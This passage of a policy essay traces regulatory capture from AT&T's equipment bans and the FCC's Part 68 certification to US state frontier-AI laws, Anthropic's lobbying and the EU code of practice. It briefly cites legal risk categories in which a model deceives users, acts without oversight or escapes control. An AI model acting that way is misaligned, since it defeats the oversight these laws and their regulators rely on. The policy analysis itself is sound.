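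Pai, a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over telephone regulation in 1934, calls the episode regulatory capture. *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, treats the letter more favourably, as one of the first federal steps towards making networks connect with one another. Historians disagree about whether the public needed a monopoly. Milton Mueller argued in the 1990s that competition had done much to bring telephones to small towns and farms, because rival systems competed to sign up subscribers. Others stress that many customers were tired of paying for two telephones and welcomed the mergers.

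The public did benefit from connection, but connection did not require a merger, since a regulator could have ordered rival exchanges to carry each other's calls. The share of households with telephone service also grew under the monopoly, from about 35% in 1920 to about 90% in 1970. But incomes rose a great deal in that period too, and the country had no competitive telephone system left for comparison.

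### The Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

A telephone company had to file its prices and conditions with the regulator in a document called a tariff. AT&T's tariff barred customers from attaching any device "not furnished by the telephone company", and AT&T could cut off anyone who did.

One such device was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the telephone and kept people nearby from overhearing the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. After AT&T's companies warned users and shops that using the cup violated the tariff, some distributors stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC held hearings in January 1950 but did not finally dismiss the complaint until December 1955.

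AT&T claimed only one physical effect, that people might leave more telephones off the hook because the cup was clumsy, and the FCC rejected this as largely guesswork. The FCC still ruled against the cup because speakers who pressed it to their faces for full privacy sounded fainter and slightly distorted, which the FCC called a public detriment.

In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), Judge David Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit set that decision aside. AT&T accepted that customers could cup a hand around the mouthpiece and speak softly, which muffled the voice at least as much as the device did, and either way only the two people on the call would notice. Bazelon held that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He added in a footnote that the system seemed inherently unfair, because AT&T could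 sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. The FCC had made this worse by taking four years to decide after the final arguments.

Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, calls 1956 an important turning point in the history of telecommunications, but AT&T gave up very little at first. The FCC ordered it to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T's revised 1957 tariff still banned devices that linked a telephone line to another communications system, and the FCC let it take effect.

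The ban covered the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter of Dallas began selling in 1959 to businesses with two-way radios. To connect a caller to someone in a truck, the operator at the base station laid the telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle. The device switched the radio to transmit while the caller spoke and back to receive when the caller stopped. Carter had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966. He sued AT&T under the antitrust laws, and the courts referred the tariff question to the FCC.

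AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for making it work. It said that if others supplied some of the parts, nobody would be clearly responsible for a fault, and outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep the general ban on outside equipment, fearing serious damage to the national network.

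The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the ban entirely. The commissioners saw no evidence that the examiner's fear was realistic. AT&T could still block harmful devices, and it could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved, leaving owners to replace outdated equipment. The commissioners objected mainly that the tariff barred harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T said it had not known that the Carterfone was harmless, though a company that cared only about safety would have wanted to find out. The commissioners considered this lack of knowledge irrelevant because AT&T had banned the device without regard to its effects.

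The Supreme Court of California later read the decision as requiring proof that a device did harm, or at least probably would, before a telephone company could ban it.

### The protective connecting arrangement

AT&T dropped the ban in 1969 but required customers to connect their own equipment through a "protective connecting arrangement", circuitry that they had to get from the telephone company. It sat between the device and the line and was meant to block dangerous voltages and excessive signals. The telephone company also had to supply the unit that sent dialling and other control signals. AT&T's own telephones didn't need the protective circuitry. Objectors told the FCC that AT&T was again assuming harm in advance, but the agency let the tariff take effect without a formal investigation.

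The condition could protect AT&T's sales by raising rivals' costs, even if AT&T earned nothing from the boxes. Suppose AT&T rented out an extension telephone for $1.00 a month, and a competitor's telephone cost its buyer the equivalent of $0.70 a month. A $0.50 monthly charge for the box would bring the total for the competitor's telephone to $1.20, and most customers would stay with AT&T. The telephone companies maintained that they charged only what the boxes cost them, which may well have been true.

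In the 4th Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), Judge Emory Widener, who sided with the telephone companies, explained why they had lost so little revenue since the Carterfone decision. He found it hard to see why anyone would buy a telephone and then rent protective circuitry that a telephone company's own model did not need.

By 1974 AT&T had nearly a hundred kinds of connecting arrangement, and by July 1978 about 1.16 million were in use, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. These arrangements therefore did not shut competitors out entirely.

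AT&T was sometimes right about the danger. In 1974 the Phonemate Corporation wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries. AT&T demanded a connecting arrangement, and the FCC assumed that four batteries could do no harm, but the machine had a design fault that could have caused harm in some circumstances. The two companies settled quietly, with AT&T supplying protective circuitry for Phonemate to build into every machine. Because the protection could be built in, customers did not need to rent a connecting arrangement.

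### What could actually go wrong

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences for a technical opinion. The Academy's panel included an assistant vice-president of AT&T and a vice-president of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, as well as engineers from computer companies and large business users. In *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), the panel agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connection would be harmful.

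The most serious danger was electric shock. Telephone technicians worked with bare hands on cables that held up to 2,700 pairs of wires, because gloves were too clumsy. A faulty device that ran on household current could send a potentially lethal 110 volts down the line, and the protectors already on telephone lines would usually not respond to that voltage.

Signals could also be too strong, as the National Academy of Sciences' *Transmission and Protection Considerations* explains. Long-distance equipment carried hundreds or thousands of calls at once. If the signals were too weak, listeners heard the constant background hiss. If they were too strong, the amplifiers distorted them and produced a second kind of noise, which grew faster than the signals did. The best balance came at an average of 16 decibels below one milliwatt on each channel. People on a call usually take turns to speak,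 and not every channel is busy, so each user could safely send 3 decibels more. A loss of 1 decibel between the local exchange and the point of reference allowed a little more again:

*Limit at the local exchange = −16 + 3 + 1 = −12 decibels relative to one milliwatt*

That is about 0.06 milliwatts, averaged over any three seconds. People talking had no reason to exceed this limit, but a company sending computer data did, because a stronger signal reduced its own errors. The stronger signal also added noise to other people's calls.

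Outside equipment could also cause two less obvious faults. The network used a tone of 2,600 cycles a second to control long-distance calls, so a device that produced a signal near that frequency could disconnect a call or cause a wrong bill. And if a badly made device upset the electrical balance between the two wires of a line, conversations could be heard on neighbouring lines.

The panel found AT&T's limits on signals reasonable, but it also concluded that engineers could define the harms to the network clearly enough for people of ordinary technical skill to guard against them. Either AT&T's boxes or a programme of published standards and properly enforced certification would protect the network, and the FCC could also use both. The panel left the decision to others because the choice depended on economics and the structure of the industry.

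### An open standard

The FCC chose certification in 1975 and completed the main rules, known as Part 68, in 1976. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines harm as electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, malfunctions of their billing equipment, and worse service for anyone other than the people on the call. The exception for people on the call follows Bazelon's reasoning that poor sound quality was a matter for the telephone's owner and the listener.

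The first version of the rules ran to 112 pages. The FCC (1997) listed the main tests when it was considering whether to align them with Canada's:

| Harm | Main tests that addressed it |
|---|---|
| Shock to workers or damage to equipment | Limits on leakage current and hazardous voltage |
| Wrong bills | Billing protection, and limits on the current a device could draw while idle |
| Worse service for other people | Limits on signal power, and balance between the two wires |

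Devices also had to undergo simulated shipping and handling stresses, because a telephone that was safe at the factory might be dangerous after its box was dropped.

A manufacturer registered each model with the FCC once, instead of having every telephone inspected. The telephone companies then had to let customers connect it. They could temporarily disconnect a device that caused harm, but they no longer decided in advance which products to allow. Manufacturers that found registration too much trouble could keep using the protective boxes. The telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same requirements, though almost everything already in use was exempt.

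| | Ban, before 1969 | Connecting arrangement, from 1969 | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled access | AT&T | AT&T, through its boxes | The FCC, under published limits |
| Whether AT&T's own telephones had to comply | No | No | Yes, with exemptions for existing equipment |
| Extra cost for a competitor's customer | No legal connection at any price | Rent for the box | Any testing and design costs that the maker passed on |

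The telephone companies and several state regulators took the FCC to court. Bell estimated that registration would cost it $94 million in the first year. The national association of state regulators estimated that freer connection would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980, mostly because of lost subsidies rather than damage to the network. States let the companies overcharge for business switchboards and extension telephones to keep basic home service cheap, and competition would reduce that revenue.

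The ban had therefore helped some of the public in a way that AT&T's safety argument did not mention, so not all of AT&T's gains from the ban were profit for its shareholders. But the subsidy did not depend on keeping other companies' equipment off the network. The court's majority pointed out that states could raise the money by charging businesses more for their lines, which the telephone companies still supplied without competition. The majority upheld the rules and accused the companies of trying to keep their "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers.

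Widener objected that the FCC had barely examined the costs. He also saw no safety reason to register the telephone companies' own equipment, which had been on the network for about a hundred years, and concluded that the real purpose was to promote competition. He was probably right about the purpose. Making AT&T register its own telephones added little to safety, but it meant that any unnecessary test AT&T persuaded the FCC to impose on others would also apply to AT&T.

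Later in 1977, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The industry also proposed that every home with a basic line should keep at least one telephone owned by the telephone company, but the FCC rejected this in August 1978.

### Harm, prices and entry afterwards

The best evidence on harm before registration comes from a dispute in 1973. State regulators studied AT&T data on 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and announced that the equipment had clearly made service worse. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'. But customers were still connecting their devices through AT&T's boxes, so neither finding shows what would happen without the boxes.

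The evidence on whether registered devices harmed the network after 1977 is mostly indirect. The telephone companies had lost in court and had every reason to publicise any damage. In its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), the FCC handed the standards and approvals to private bodies and said it did not expect harm to rise measurably. Since then manufacturers have been able to get a certificate from a private body or declare for themselves that a product complies, as the FCC's *Common carrier services* sets out. The FCC probably would not have done this if it had seen widespread damage from registered devices. Still, the absence of known damage is weaker evidence than a count of faults before and after the change would be.

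The FCC told the White House budget office in 2026 that the rules had created a competitive market, cut prices and brought consumers many new kinds of equipment, but it gave no figures. The rules' effect on prices is uncertain, because electronics were becoming cheaper anyway and the breakup of AT&T in 1984 changed the market again. Their effect on market entry is easier to see. Many early computer users had to press a telephone handset into rubber cups to send data as sound. Once registration took effect, modem makers could sell a device that plugged straight into the phone jack.

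The telephone case is unusually informative because in most industries nobody has tried a different rule with the same purpose, so nobody can tell how much of a burdensome rule is necessary for safety. Here, a panel that included AT&T's own people found that certification could protect the network as well as the boxes could, so the extra burden the boxes placed on competitors added no safety that the network needed. The earlier ban is even harder to defend, since it applied even to a plastic cup. AT&T may have sincerely believed in its responsibility for the whole system, but competitors were kept out either way.

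The separation may be less clean than this suggests. An AT&T box could protect the network even if a device wore out or its maker had cheated on the tests, whereas certification depended on honest manufacturers and some enforcement. In 1968 nobody had yet written a standard that every maker could use, so requiring the boxes temporarily was easier to justify than keeping the requirement for the eight or nine years that followed.

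### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers could list the harms to a telephone network and measure most of them in volts or milliwatts. Nobody has a comparable scale for how much an AI model helps someone build a weapon, or for how likely it is to deceive its user. Regulators can adopt an open technical standard for AI, but they cannot yet set many of its numerical limits. If they rely instead on expert judgement, many of the experts will work for the leading developers, and those developers could gain the kind of discretion that Part 68 took away from AT&T.

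Testing one telephone also showed fairly well how a million identical ones would behave. An AI model, however, receives new requests every day, and its customers connect it to tools and data that its developer never tested it with.

Mistakes were easier to correct on the telephone network as well. If a registered answering machine proved faulty, the telephone company could disconnect it, and the damage would usually stay within one cable or exchange. A developer that has published a dangerous model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. AI regulators therefore have a better reason than AT&T had to demand proof of safety in advance, though their ways of getting it are much less reliable.

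## Disclosure laws for frontier developers in US states and the EU

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws, which mostly require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Most large AI companies opposed the strict bill, and some of them supported the milder laws.

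### California's vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing. A developer running 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about three months to reach 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour per chip, the training would cost about $140 million.

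AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

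The state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, those limits were $100 million and $300 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

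Supporters denied that the bill would hurt small companies, and the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* promised that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have little or no new duties. That was true of their direct duties, but many start-ups build on models that Meta and others publish for anyone to download and modify. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model, including copies that others had cheaply modified, did not cause disasters. A cautious developer might have stopped publishing its models, and start-ups with no duties under the bill would then have lost free models to build on.

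### Who fought the bill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered in July 2024 to support the bill if the legislature changed it. It wanted the state to penalise developers for disasters instead of policing their precautions in advance, and it opposed creating a new regulator. An earlier draft, summarised by LegiPlex, had included a Frontier Model Division and exposed developers to perjury charges. In August, Wiener removed both, narrowed the penalties, and changed the required standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

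OpenAI opposed even the amended bill, arguing that Congress should set the rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also objected, Meta largely because of the bill's effect on downloadable models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator campaigned against it on behalf of small companies. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, saying that thresholds based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

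Leading developers opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they wanted it as a barrier to competitors. The bill exempted nearly every small rival, and its penalties were highest for the companies with the biggest models. It would therefore have imposed substantial costs on incumbents while giving them little direct protection. OpenAI and Google might have sold more access to their own models if Meta had withdrawn its free ones, but they still opposed the bill.

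Their opposition does not prove that the bill would have left competition unharmed, as the 1962 drug law showed. It also does not prove that the bill would have improved safety, since companies oppose useless rules that cost them money.

### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, which they published in June 2025. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that a new bill, SB 53, would put them into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

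AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer" that has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A start-up that adapts someone else's model qualifies only if it uses that much computing power itself. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

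A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime while nobody is overseeing it, or escaping control. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally to the state.

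Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses. Like large developers, they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trains a very large model faces no fine for neglecting these duties. Its employees can still sue if it punishes them for reporting a danger.

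The law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A developer that promises extensive testing and skips some of it can be fined, while one that promises very little complies by doing that little. The state could still embarrass the second developer over its weak framework, because developers must publish their frameworks. They must also publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days.

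SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns":

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
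| Power to change which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Assessments of risks from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

At least one definition, that of a catastrophe, became broader. The threshold had been 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. According to the same analysis, audits would not start until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

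*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who could safely report a danger. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. SB 1047 would have covered every employee, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident must now rely on California's general whistleblower law.

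Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the committee listed as a supporter. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless amended, although some of these groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with the EU's code of practice or an agreement with a federal agency in place of state requirements. The final law includes a much narrower provision that lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs acknowledged that it made some allowance for start-ups, but warned that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze them out and entrench the largest firms.

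The legislature's amendments raised the revenue threshold and dropped the audits, which reduced the burden on growing competitors, so they don't look like an attempt at entrenchment. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have wanted to keep the threshold low and the audits expensive. The changes could still be regulatory capture if the audits and higher penalties would have made the public safer and industry lobbying got them removed.

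SB 53 may still favour companies that already published safety frameworks. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers were doing so voluntarily, though not all gave enough information. Anthropic already had such a framework, so it had little to lose from a duty to publish one. Parke-Davis similarly asked in 1902 for standards it already met. But the competitors facing new costs under SB 53 are other companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can easily afford to write a safety plan.

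The revenue threshold leaves a gap for well-funded developers with little revenue. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. Such a developer could train a very powerful model while subject only to the lighter duties. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank lagged behind the bank's growth in much the same way. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and that it might then need another law.

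### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) described the bill as applying to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. They had to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate precautions against unreasonable risks of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million.

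Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried publicly that fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of most AI regulation, answered this kind of objection by arguing that very few start-ups spend nine figures on computing, and those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. Salib also pointed out that any fine or compliance burden weighs more on small firms than on large ones, so this complaint by itself would count against every law. The opponents needed to describe a better bill and show that Congress was likely to pass it.

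Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewrite replaced much of the bill with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for federal legislation. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026).

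The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that made these changes, goes further than California's law in a few ways. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets the maximum penalty for repeated violations at $3 million, three times California's. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write new reporting rules without waiting for the legislature. A large developer must file a statement of ownership and contacts with this office before operating a frontier model in New York. This resembles the registration that Altman suggested in 2023 as an alternative to licensing, since the office cannot reject a properly completed statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

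Large developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", which the bill does not define. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and ten developers are large enough to pay. If they split the cost equally, each pays $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.005% for one earning $20 billion. If they pay in proportion to revenue, both companies pay the same percentage. The state can decide how to split the cost by regulation, and smaller developers have good reason to follow that decision.

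In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when it enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups criticised its effects on liability and open-source work. OpenAI backed the bill less than two years after opposing a California bill that also mandated audits, although the Illinois law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

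The Illinois requirements below come from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the starting dates in the signed law.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Illinois |
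| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Full duties apply above | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
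| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of trade secrets in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

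These conditions prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can hire another one the next year. A drug company that dislikes the FDA's judgement can't replace the FDA with another reviewer. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's disclosure requirements and followed its own framework, but need not decide whether the model is safe, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year.

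### Amodei's account and his critics

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's part in these fights in a post on X. 凤凰网科技 published a full Chinese translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

Amodei wrote that every large AI company hated SB 1047, far more than ordinary legislation. He concluded early that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large company became neutral, and he did not count Anthropic, with its 500 employees, as large. He spent several hours a day for weeks on the bill, drafted alternative structures for it, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition and, he believes, nearly succeeded. After they refused, Anthropic published its cautious support, and he called the governor.

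Amodei also read economic theory to see whether warnings about regulatory capture were justified. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that critics apply the idea to AI in a way that makes almost no sense. By his account, SB 53 drew partly on a stronger draft that Anthropic had prepared earlier, but the bill's author had to compromise until a large company other than Anthropic was at least neutral. Amodei regards the law as a beginning, and says it allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts and to play a key part in Illinois.

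Lansing (2026) is more critical of Anthropic in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writing that it publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. The two accounts partly describe different times. Anthropic did not support SB 1047 as it stood in July 2024, but cautiously supported the amended version in August. Lansing is right, though, that Anthropic endorsed a law with fewer duties than the bill it had asked California to soften.

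Amodei has a good case against critics who think the state laws were designed to crush start-ups. The thresholds exempt nearly all start-ups, most large companies resisted the strictest bill, and lobbying made the later bill easier on smaller developers. His case is weaker against the charge of capture in the broader sense. If a safety bill needs a large company's consent to pass, the large companies effectively have a veto. They can use it to remove the provisions that burden them most, which in SB 53 included the audits.

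Whether Anthropic's compromises helped the public depends on what would have happened without them. Amodei is confident that SB 1047 could never have become law in its original form. But the legislature passed the amended version over the industry's objections, so the bill needed only the governor's signature, and a company's neutrality might or might not have changed his mind. Amodei also blames safety advocates for pushing too strong a bill and making the issue partisan, which he thinks strengthened the coalition against regulation in 2025 and 2026. Nobody can test this claim, and Andreessen Horowitz would have had reasons to oppose AI regulation anyway.

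Lansing also quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, which warned investors that the regulation the company advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". This warning is the opposite of what JPMorgan's chief executive told analysts about bank rules, but it is equally weak evidence, because a prospectus lists every conceivable risk so that investors cannot later claim they were not warned. Still, a company that expected regulation to bring it large profits by weakening competitors would have taken a legal risk by concealing that expectation behind such a warning.

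The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that weak regulation can do as much harm as none by making companies' existing behaviour seem legitimate. It is most worried about a federal law that would require basic disclosures and prevent states from demanding more. Illinois is some evidence against this fear as long as states remain free to act, because it copied most of California's law and added the audits that California had dropped. If Congress had made California's rules the national maximum in 2025, Illinois could not have added those audits.

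### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to most state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total. Meta separately set aside about $65 million for state elections.

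The donors can't have spent this much just to avoid the cost of SB 53, whose largest fine is $1 million per violation. They were probably more worried about the laws that might follow it, and investors with stakes in hundreds of AI companies would lose from any rule that slowed the whole industry. OpenAI's position was especially unclear, since the company supported the Illinois law while Brockman, its president, helped fund the main opponents of state regulation. He gave the money personally, so the donations may not have reflected the company's policy. Anthropic's motives are also unclear from its donation.

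### The EU's code of practice

The European Union regulates more developers than the American states do. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, gives companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe basic duties, including documenting the model, respecting copyright and summarising the training data. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

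The Act describes these duties broadly, so the Commission arranged for a voluntary code of practice explaining how developers could meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the work, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups, and published the final text on 10 July 2025 after three drafts. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and calls for them to write a safety framework, report on each model before release and, in many cases, let independent evaluators test it.

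Large developers had better access than most participants to the experts drafting the code. The Commission invited model providers to separate workshops with the experts, while civil society groups mostly had to send written comments and vote on questions through an online platform. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called this privileged access. The companies had a legitimate reason to attend, since only they knew how they tested their largest models, but they also wanted a less demanding code. In the third draft, the experts moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks every developer had to assess to a list of risks to consider.

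The companies had lobbied just as hard over the Act itself. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* cites Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry. It also notes that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Act while publicly calling for regulation, and that Meta sent policymakers 134 pages of suggested changes.

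OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the code. So did some much smaller companies, but most of these were far below the threshold for systemic risk and took on only the lighter chapters. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act a week before it agreed to sign, so its signature does not mean it liked the rules.

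Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Enforcement is more predictable for signatories, because they can expect the Commission to concentrate on whether they follow the code. A large company with many lawyers can do without this predictability more easily than a start-up can.

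Several features make the European rules easier for small developers. Under the code, they can comply in simpler ways and ask the Commission's AI Office for help. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and those duties cover only the modification.

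The penalties make less allowance for small developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue therefore risks a fine of at most €300 million, or 3% of its revenue, while one with €50 million risks up to €15 million, or 30%. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would probably not demand the maximum from a small developer. But a start-up's lawyers and investors still have to consider that possibility, whereas an equivalent company in California faces no fine.

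### What compliance might cost

Official cost estimates mostly concern other parts of the EU Act. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company selling AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Testing a frontier model for deception or for help with biological weapons is different work and probably costs more. But even ten times the upper setup estimate would be only about 3% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

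Complying with the American laws should cost even less for companies that already publish safety frameworks, because they can reuse much of the same material in all three states and in Europe. Audits will add the largest new expense. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, and one with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.025%. Even the 1% expense is unlikely to put a company out of business if it can afford to train a frontier model.

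As with the GDPR, the laws could affect smaller firms more through their customers than through compliance costs. If customers come to prefer suppliers with a published audit, a smaller company that Illinois exempts could feel it has to buy one anyway, and the exemption would save it much less than the legislature intended.

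## Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. Anthropic had supported the state laws in California and Illinois, but many safety advocates thought its own bill was too weak. They compared it with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in July.

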